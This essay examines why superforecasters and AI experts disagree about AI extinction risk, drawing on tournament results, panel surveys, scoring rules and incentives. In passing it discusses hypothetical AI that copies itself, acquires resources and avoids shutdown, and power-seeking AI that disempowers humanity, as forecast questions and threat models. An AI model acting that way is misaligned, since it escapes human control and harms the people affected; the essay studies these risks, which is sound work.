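Some participants blamed the tournament itself. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote in comments quoted by Astral Codex Ten that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the latest round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He wanted to concentrate on a few decisive questions, but the organisers asked people to cover at least 15 of the 59. The experts' knowledge also gave them no visible advantage on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38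 questions with known outcomes.

Others complained about the discussions. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another said he had never changed his mind in a comment thread. A third wondered whether putting people into teams of experts and superforecasters had made them stubborn.

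McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become this century. Answers to the institute's later questions only partly support this. When it asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area, would exist by 2070, their median estimate of AI extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is a third of the experts' unconditional estimate of 3%.

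### Bringing the two sides together

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with a narrower subject and more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

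Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the human population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

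The team chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap is not itself a finding. Its selection also linked opinion to community, because staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned participants. But each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding and lack of time are poor explanations for why they continued to disagree.

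The team then asked what evidence would change people's minds before 2030. A useful question of this kind, which they call a crux, is one whose answer would move someone's estimate a long way. They illustrate one with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear. If it does, his estimate will rise to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is his current 1%:

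0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't, because several more years of progress would have passed without the abilities they feared. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

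Many of the facts that would change one side's view would not change the other's. The questions most informative to the concerned participants were about alignment research, while those most informative to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The sceptics wanted to see a danger demonstrated before they gave it much weight, while the concerned participants were more willing to rely on a theoretical argument with several steps. The sceptics' preference for demonstrations does not show whether their stakes influenced them, because a sceptic could have it with no career at stake or out of a wish to protect a reputation for hard-headedness.

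### A thousand years instead of a century

The two sides' estimates were much closer when the team asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction caused by AI, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a median chance of 40% that at least one of these would happen, and the sceptics gave 30%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) says that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on this timescale.

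Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. Some sceptics argued that an AI would need physical as well as cognitive abilities to do great harm, and that people would remain necessary for many awkward tasks.

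The longer period explains only part of the gap. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%, roughly a twentieth of that. The rest of the gap must come from harms less severe than an existential catastrophe, or from an expectation that the danger will grow after this century.

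The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden end to humanity is unlikely. The concerned participants reasoned that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when humans reached their continents. Someone who starts from the sceptics' comparison will give a low estimate for this century regardless of who employs her.

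### Stakes and assumptions

The follow-up makes it unlikely that the sceptics refused to admit that AI could be dangerous. They gave a 30% chance of severe harm, which someone defending the technology would be unlikely to concede, and several said that even a 1% risk was too high. Financial interest is also a poor explanation for their low estimates, since most of them were superforecasters, not AI developers.

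Stakes are harder to rule out on the concerned side. Grants and jobs in AI safety depend on the danger arriving soon enough for today's work to matter. People with those jobs therefore have a reason to prefer early dates, while neither group has a stake in disagreeing about the distant future. But selection would produce the same results, since people who sincerely expect AI to take over by 2045 are also the most likely to choose such work.

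People's assumptions can come from their community. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people treat a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though it could also reflect a wish to conform. Even if nobody fears disapproval, two groups could keep disagreeing widely for years if people in each wait for their peers to change their minds first.

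## Have superforecasters been more accurate about AI than experts?

The superforecasters' distance from the AI industry doesn't make their low estimates accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-range questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38, but both groups underestimated progress on the AI questions, the superforecasters by more. It is much harder to tell from these results which group is right about extinction.

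### The first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in the tournament, presumably because many of its 59 topics included questions about several dates. It has scored 38 of them, covering AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute compared the 2022 forecasts with what happened, then expressed the gaps between groups in standard deviations.

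The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to arise by chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the participant ranked 97th out of 100.

However, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Neither rule is useful for forecasting human extinction, because both predict that it will never happen.

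The equal overall scores could also hide opposite errors. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, especially the experts. For 2024, the experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI.

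The superforecasters erred in the same direction as the experts on both AI and climate, so a stake in the technology is not needed to explain either mistake. The climate specialists' optimism is consistent with people talking up the field they work in, but the AI experts underestimated progress in their own field.

### Four surprises about AI

Three of the AI questions were about how well language models would score on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

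This table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred. The last two columns give Brier scores, with each question scored as a yes-or-no forecast. Lower scores are better.

| Question | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
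| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The outcome counts as 1 because AI did win gold, so the calculation for the Olympiad is:

Experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835

Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955

An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten both groups. The experts' advantage of 0.12 looks modest because, once an event has happened, the Brier score penalises all forecasts near zero almost equally. But the experts thought gold was 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so a reader who trusted both groups equally beforehand should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 on this question.

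Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives odds of about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results were independent. Rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to a single surprise, and the right odds are probably nearer 4 to 1 than 65 to 1. A 2.3% forecast also isn't necessarily bad just because the event occurred, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries.

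The superforecasters could do much worse than the experts on AI and still tie with them overall because only four of the 38 questions were about AI. Their average Brier score on those four was 0.24 worse than the experts'. If the institute had scored all 38 questions this way, an average advantage of about 0.03 on the other 34 would have been enough for a tie.

Forecasts of spending on AI training follow the same pattern. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Epoch estimated that the largest training run in 2023 cost $60 million. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was also $60 million, while the superforecasters' was $35 million, well below Epoch's estimate for the year before. Epoch estimated that this spending was growing by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' range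 was 6% to 11%, and the experts' was 6% to 20%. Epoch's figures are also estimates, but the bottom of its growth range is well above the top of the experts' range.

### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

XPT participants made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nearly everyone underestimated what followed. More recent forecasts come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

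One LEAP forecast has already proved too low. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score any AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts expected, so the 2026 question must resolve at 33% or higher.

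The forecast missed by only about three problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had just 15, so 33% means five correct answers and a forecast of 14% means about two. The best earlier models had solved one problem each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. The institute's summary gives the 2026 median for experts but not for superforecasters, so this result doesn't show which group was more accurate. The two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions in that survey, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

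The next result is due at the end of 2026. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by then, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. These forecasts are only six minutes apart, so the outcome will provide almost no evidence about which group is better. For eight-hour tasks, the superforecasters' median date was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, so the superforecasters now expect faster progress on this measure.

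The superforecasters have also moved towards the experts on AI's broader effects. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap halved in nine months because the superforecasters moved further. We'd expect this if the experts had been closer to the truth, but the superforecasters may simply have followed expert opinion. The importance scores also don't distinguish good effects from bad ones.

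Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were already worried about AI, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo humans at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. The group expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the best AI got 40.7%. Their forecast was too high for a test of software repairs (88%, against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a test of hacking skills (62%, against an actual 82%).

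These people guessed too low on the questions closest to their fears, which suggests that a wish to be proved right did not make them exaggerate. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion. They did overestimate public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. The worried XPT participants had also overestimated how alarmed other people were.

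These 421 people made their forecasts when ChatGPT was already two years old and looked one year ahead, so their record is not directly comparable with the XPT's. The survey also had no similar group of sceptics, but respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### From three years to eighty

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the XPT participants who did best on the short-range questions also agreed about the long-range ones, which could have given readers a view to adopt. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' beliefs about the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of each long-term risk were all close to zero.

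This counts against either side's claim that the better forecasters agree with it, but the test was weak. 169 participants started and roughly 111 finished, which puts the margin of error on a correlation between 0.15 and 0.19, so the test could have missed a modest relationship. The accuracy scores also combined AI questions with questions about hydrogen prices and carbon capture, so someone could understand AI very well and still have a poor overall score, or the reverse.

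The superforecasters' reputation also rests on forecasts over much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. The XPT's deadline of 2100 was about 95 times as far away as the 300-day mark.

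Tests of forecasts over decades are rare, and researchers have had to choose easy questions for them. *Long range subjective probability* revisits questions that forecasters answered in 1988 and 1997 for Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, some of which nobody could fully score until 2022. To give the forecasters what the paper calls a "sporting chance", the researchers concentrated on whether national borders would shift and which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Both change slowly and have known causes, so predicting them well would be weak evidence that anyone can foresee the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

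### What a quiet 2030 would show

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Among them is whether AI has caused a catastrophe. The AI experts' median probability was 0.35% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. The experts therefore gave a 99.65% chance of no catastrophe, and the superforecasters gave 99.99%. If none occurs, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of

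0.9999 ÷ 0.9965 ≈ 1.003.

A reader who began at 50% for each group should then give the superforecasters 50.09%. Doubling the odds in their favour would take about 200 such quiet periods. A catastrophe would shift the odds towards the experts by a factor of 35.

The same calculation works for other outcomes:

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Group favoured | Factor |
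|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI won Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Experts | 3.7 |
| No AI catastrophe by 2030 | 99.65% | 99.99% | Superforecasters | 1.003 |
| No AI catastrophe by 2100 | 88% | 97.87% | Superforecasters | 1.11 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 9% | 1% | Experts | 9 |
| Bostrom does not affirm it by 2030 | 91% | 99% | Superforecasters | 1.09 |

Even if humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, a reader undecided between the superforecasters and the experts should raise their confidence in the superforecasters' forecast only from 50% to about 53%, because the experts also thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

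The question about Bostrom, a philosopher whom the tournament used as a judge of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, could shift opinion much more. But like the Olympiad question, it tests how quickly AI improves. Neither result can settle the argument about extinction without an explanation of how the speed of progress is connected to danger.

### Does faster progress mean more danger?

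Critics can argue that superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years probably underestimated extinction for the same reason. This argument holds only if their low extinction estimates depend on expecting slow progress. Their answers in a separate survey partly support that. Their median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, lower than their tournament forecast of 0.38%, but it rose to 1% when the institute asked them to assume AGI by 2070.

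The argument also depends on benchmark scores tracking the abilities that would make AI dangerous. Epoch AI warns against reading too much into these scores, because test problems tend to be tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who thinks it is decades away. They differ mainly over how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

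Raising the superforecasters' estimates because of the benchmark results also assumes that they haven't already corrected their mistake. They have clearly corrected some of it, because LEAP's superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts do. The benchmark results may be a reason to raise their 2022 estimates, but not to raise their 2026 forecasts by the same amount.

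Defenders of the superforecasters reply that someone can expect fast progress towards extremely capable AI and still expect people to keep control of it. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100, compared with the AI experts' 87%. That gap is too small to explain an eightfold difference in their extinction estimates. The sceptics in the follow-up study were even more confident that AI would outperform people in most fields this century, yet they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%.

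This defence works only if the danger depends mostly on what happens after powerful AI arrives, and very little on when it arrives. That is hard to accept fully, because if AGI comes in 2035 instead of 2070, researchers will have 35 fewer years to learn how to control it. The superforecasters seem to agree that timing matters, since they would hardly have raised their estimate to 1% if they thought the date made no difference.

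It also assumes that superforecasters are better at judging whether people will keep control of AI than at judging how fast AI will progress. If they reached both judgments by the rule that the world usually changes slowly, the rule failed on the AI benchmarks, which is a reason to trust it less when they apply it to extinction. If they instead studied the ways people might lose control of AI and found them implausible, being surprised by AI's results on mathematics tests gives them much less reason to reconsider. Epoch mentions a study on a question closer to the danger itself, in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work that could be misused.

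By their own reasoning, then, the superforecasters of 2022 should have raised their estimate of extinction towards 1% as AI advanced. Justifying the experts' 3% would require evidence about whether people can keep control of AI, which the benchmarks don't provide. The experts also underestimated progress, so the same correction would raise their estimate and could leave the gap between the groups just as wide.

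## Are superforecasters disinterested enough to serve as a baseline?

Superforecasters have less to gain from a particular answer about AI risk than company staff or safety researchers do. That makes it tempting to treat their estimate as the neutral one and to read any other group's distance from it as bias. A group would have to meet four conditions to serve as a baseline of this kind:

1. Its members gain no money or work by giving a high or a low answer.
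2. They don't belong to a community that identifies with one answer.
3. They earn a reward for being accurate on this very question.
4. Their views on the question had no effect on who recruited them or whether they took part.

Superforecasters meet the conditions on money and recruitment well, and the condition on group identity less well. Nobody can meet the condition on rewards when the question is human extinction.

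### Who pays them

LEAP pays superforecasters $1,000 a year and experts $2,000 for completing its monthly surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median expert spent 44, so superforecasters earned about $56 an hour and experts about $227. Panellists can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. None of this money depends on whether an answer is high or low. The equity that Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI was worth 2,000 times a superforecaster's annual fee.

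Open Philanthropy and a donor called Craig Falls fund LEAP, and Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2023 ESPAI. Superforecasters who wanted to please a funder with ties to effective altruism would presumably give high estimates. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, to have superforecasters review a report on AI risk by Joe Carlsmith, one of Open Philanthropy's own analysts. The superforecasters nevertheless estimated the risk at a fifth of Carlsmith's figure.

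Good Judgment has a commercial stake, since it sells forecasts made by people and could lose business if customers came to believe that AI forecasts just as well. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* disputes claims that AI models have already caught up with superforecasters. The objections may be sound, since the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the models are now answering different ones. Superforecasters who get work through the company also benefit if AI's abilities look limited, which could lead them to forecast slower AI progress. There is little sign of this in 2026, when they expect some milestones sooner than the experts do.

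### A reputation for caution

Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment's public forecasting site. Forecasts of little change over the next year are usually right, because few governments fall or borders move in that time. People who built a reputation this way may see a high estimate of extinction risk as a beginner's mistake. Few of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, but they have their own community, with its own idea of good judgment.

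Superforecasters also have a reputational incentive to give low estimates. A superforecaster's peers may think her gullible if she says 20% and nothing happens for years, whereas nobody would survive to criticize her if she said 0.1% and humanity died out. Safety researchers face the opposite pressure, since their colleagues are more likely to object to 0.1% than to 20%.

A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can tell one small risk from another. On average, a wrong probability adds the square of the error to a forecaster's Brier penalty. Giving 0.1% to events that happen 2% of the time adds only (0.02 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.0004 per question, while saying 70% when the true figure is 80% adds 0.01, about 28 times as much. A forecaster could therefore understate every rare danger by a factor of 20 and still finish near the top of a tournament.

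However, superforecasters' caution about AI can change. When LEAP first asked about AI's importance by 2040, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought it would most likely rank with credit cards. Nine months later, the largest group (43%) thought it would most likely rank with electricity. People who had staked their reputations on AI being overhyped would have found it harder to give that answer.

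### Why no scoring rule can reward a forecast of extinction

Suppose that a tournament asks for the probability of extinction, *p*. It pays 1 − *p*² if humanity survives and 1 − (1 − *p*)² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the true probability is *r* expects to earn

(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*²) + *r*[1 − (1 − *p*)²].

This is highest when *p* = *r*, so she does best by giving her honest opinion. But nobody survives to collect the second payment. Without it, her expected payment is (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*²), which is highest when *p* = 0, even if she thinks extinction is 90% likely. A different formula wouldn't help, since any rule that rewards accuracy pays survivors most for having said zero.

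Most forecasters would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity and could still collect a prize, but they would have to wait until 2100. At 5% interest, a $1,000 prize due in 74 years is worth about $27 today.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly. They propose adding reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used. But this method can't reveal a bias that the whole group shares, because superforecasters who were all too cautious in the same way would still predict one another very well.

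Experts fail this condition too, so it is no reason to prefer their estimates. But failing it weakens superforecasters' claim to authority more, because that claim is based on questions where they found out whether they were right.

### How they came to be asked

The superforecasters qualified by answering questions that mostly had nothing to do with AI, and many did so years before ChatGPT, so their views on AI can't have affected who earned the title. Few of them declined to join LEAP, which invited 67 and has 60 on its panel. By contrast, only 280 of the 4,013 experts on LEAP's sampling lists (7%) had completed a survey when the institute described the panel in late 2025.

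The experts who joined LEAP differed from the wider group invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. The definition of a tie is deliberately broad and includes working for an employer with funding from the movement. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the invited experts but 8% of those who responded. The institute gives more weight to under-represented groups to correct for this, and reports that the correction leaves its main results unchanged.

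Some groups of forecasters fail this test. Epoch AI reports that most of the 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 came through a newsletter and posts on X by AI Digest, whose followers were probably already interested in AI risk. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' follow-up study also fail it, because the team picked them for their views.

### Skilled forecasters with closer ties to effective altruism

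If forecasting skill led to one answer, groups of skilled forecasters from different social circles should give similar estimates. Samotsvety is a small forecasting group whose members have strong records, mostly on Good Judgment's public site, and include a few superforecasters. It found some members through social connections and acknowledges that this brought in more effective altruists. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%.

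Eli Lifland, one of its founders, worried that readers would suspect in-group bias, so he also combined the answers of the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined:

| Question | All 11 members | The 5 not highly engaged before joining |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
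| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% |

The five were less worried than the group as a whole, but slightly more confident that AI would transform the world this century. In this group, involvement in the movement is associated more with believing that AI is dangerous than with believing that it will be powerful.

The sample is very small. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers before averaging, so the 14% combines only three people's forecasts. Estimates across the group ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Several of the people with few earlier ties had also become more involved in effective altruism since joining, so the community may have influenced their answers.

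Even so, 14% is more than six times the 2.13% that the 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave for an AI catastrophe. Some of the gap comes from the difference between the questions, since AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity. The members had also spent several weekly meetings on Carlsmith's report, and they may have learned something the other superforecasters didn't know, or they may have persuaded one another.

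### The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report

Good Judgment's reviewers assessed the same report, so lack of exposure to its arguments can't explain why they gave much lower estimates than Samotsvety. The report divides the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six claims. Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, so multiplying all six gives the overall risk. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares his own figures with the reviewers' final ones from May 2023:

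| Claim | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 80% |
| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe will be much harder than making it merely useful | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
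| This will amount to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three claims. The product of their medians for these claims is 42%, against his 21%. For the last three claims, the product is 0.5%, a fiftieth of his 25%. The product of all six medians is about 0.2%, lower than the superforecasters' stated 1%, because the medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the overall answers.

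A general habit of dismissing dramatic claims about AI can't explain this pattern, because these superforecasters expected powerful AI that is hard to make safe. But they apparently expected people to contain the damage. They gave only 40% to the last claim, that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that this is largely a question of ethics, and skill at forecasting elections doesn't make anyone an authority on ethics.

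Lifland thinks the report's structure lowers estimates. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that the report focuses on how people might avoid a catastrophe, when it should ask how they could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The structure may have affected the two groups differently, because Good Judgment's reviewers estimated each step and Samotsvety's members gave a single overall probability.

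A separate question that didn't use the six steps allows a closer comparison. The Good Judgment superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. Samotsvety's answer to a similar question was 38%, or 23% among the five forecasters with few earlier ties to effective altruism. Samotsvety's question also covered catastrophes from people misusing AI, but Lifland was thinking mainly of misaligned takeovers and guessed that several others were too. The two groups had similar skills and had studied the same report, but their estimates differed by a factor of four to six.

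Carlsmith doesn't report how many of the reviewers had ties to effective altruism, so the comparison can't show that ties to the movement caused the difference. It does show that forecasting skill and familiarity with the arguments don't prevent people from giving very different answers.

### The 2026 surveys

LEAP offers a more recent comparison between 60 superforecasters and 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy. The institute began the surveys in June 2025 and plans to continue them for at least three years. Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute repeats some in later surveys to see whether the same people have changed their minds.

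Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Panellists most often expected it to result from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

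Superforecasters therefore take some kinds of harm from AI seriously. But a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would cause about 16 million times as many deaths as the 50 in this question, so someone can expect a deadly power grid failure and still think that AI will never threaten civilisation.

The same survey asked about an AI catastrophe under two assumptions. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, whereas under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

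| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's post gives no superforecaster medians for this question, the one that would show most directly whether the 2022 gap persists. It also doesn't divide the experts by employer. In LEAP's first three waves, forecasts differed little among industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, but those waves covered the pace and uses of AI, not catastrophe.

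A split by employer would also be imprecise. In late 2025, 20 of the panel's experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If panellists' answers about catastrophe varied as widely as ESPAI respondents' answers about extinction, a comparison between these 20 and the other experts would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the experts' median estimate under rapid progress.

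### Has the 2022 gap narrowed?

The gap between experts and superforecasters on the pace of AI progress has closed or even reversed, for AGI as well as for eight-hour software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the superforecasters expected it in 2047 and the experts in 2050.

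A new panel doesn't explain all of this movement, because the same superforecasters rated AI's importance higher than they had nine months earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeating such surveys may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The participants had plenty of new evidence. While Wave 8 was open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks of just over three hours, close to what both groups expected by the end of the year.

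It is harder to tell whether the two groups now agree more about catastrophe. In 2022, the AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, compared with 2.13% for the superforecasters. Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave only 10%, so they were probably less worried than the tournament's AI experts, although AI had advanced a great deal since then. The change of panel is a likely reason. The tournament recruited heavily among people who worked on existential risk, whereas LEAP also includes many economists and policy specialists, and its weighting reduces the share of experts with ties to effective altruism to 12%.

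The conditional questions add another complication, because neither figure is an overall forecast. Suppose that an expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance, moderate progress 50% and slow progress 25%, and puts the risk under moderate progress at 5%. Her overall estimate is then

0.25 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.25 × 2% = 5.5%.

If superforecasters still gave 2.13%, the experts' estimate would now be 2.6 times theirs, down from 5.6 times in 2022. The ratio would have fallen because the institute had asked a different set of experts, not because anyone had changed their mind.

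Superforecasters may also have raised their estimates of catastrophe as they came to expect faster progress. People seem to connect the two strongly, since the experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. But the superforecasters remain more hopeful about AI than the experts. In Wave 8, 70% of them expected it to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts.

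### Should readers use them as a baseline?

The case for superforecasters is strongest where the suspected stake is money. Their role doesn't give them a large block of equity in an AI company, and they don't depend on grants for AI safety. They are also used to changing their estimates when the evidence changes, and they have recently done so on AI. The interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* says only that experts and accurate forecasters might both be wrong, and that readers can still start from what each group believes and say openly why they disagree.

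Carlsmith gives another reason to take superforecasters seriously, even for someone unconvinced by their arguments. If higher estimates from them would have made him more confident in his own view, then to be consistent he should let their lower estimates make him less confident. He lowered his confidence only somewhat, partly because nobody has tested superforecasters over such long periods.

His argument works only if the superforecasters thought carefully about the question. A participant in the 2022 tournament replied to his post that most superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments in any depth and that people in the participant's subgroup hardly argued at all. That is one person's experience, but it fits McCluskey's complaint that he couldn't get other superforecasters to look closely at the evidence on AI.

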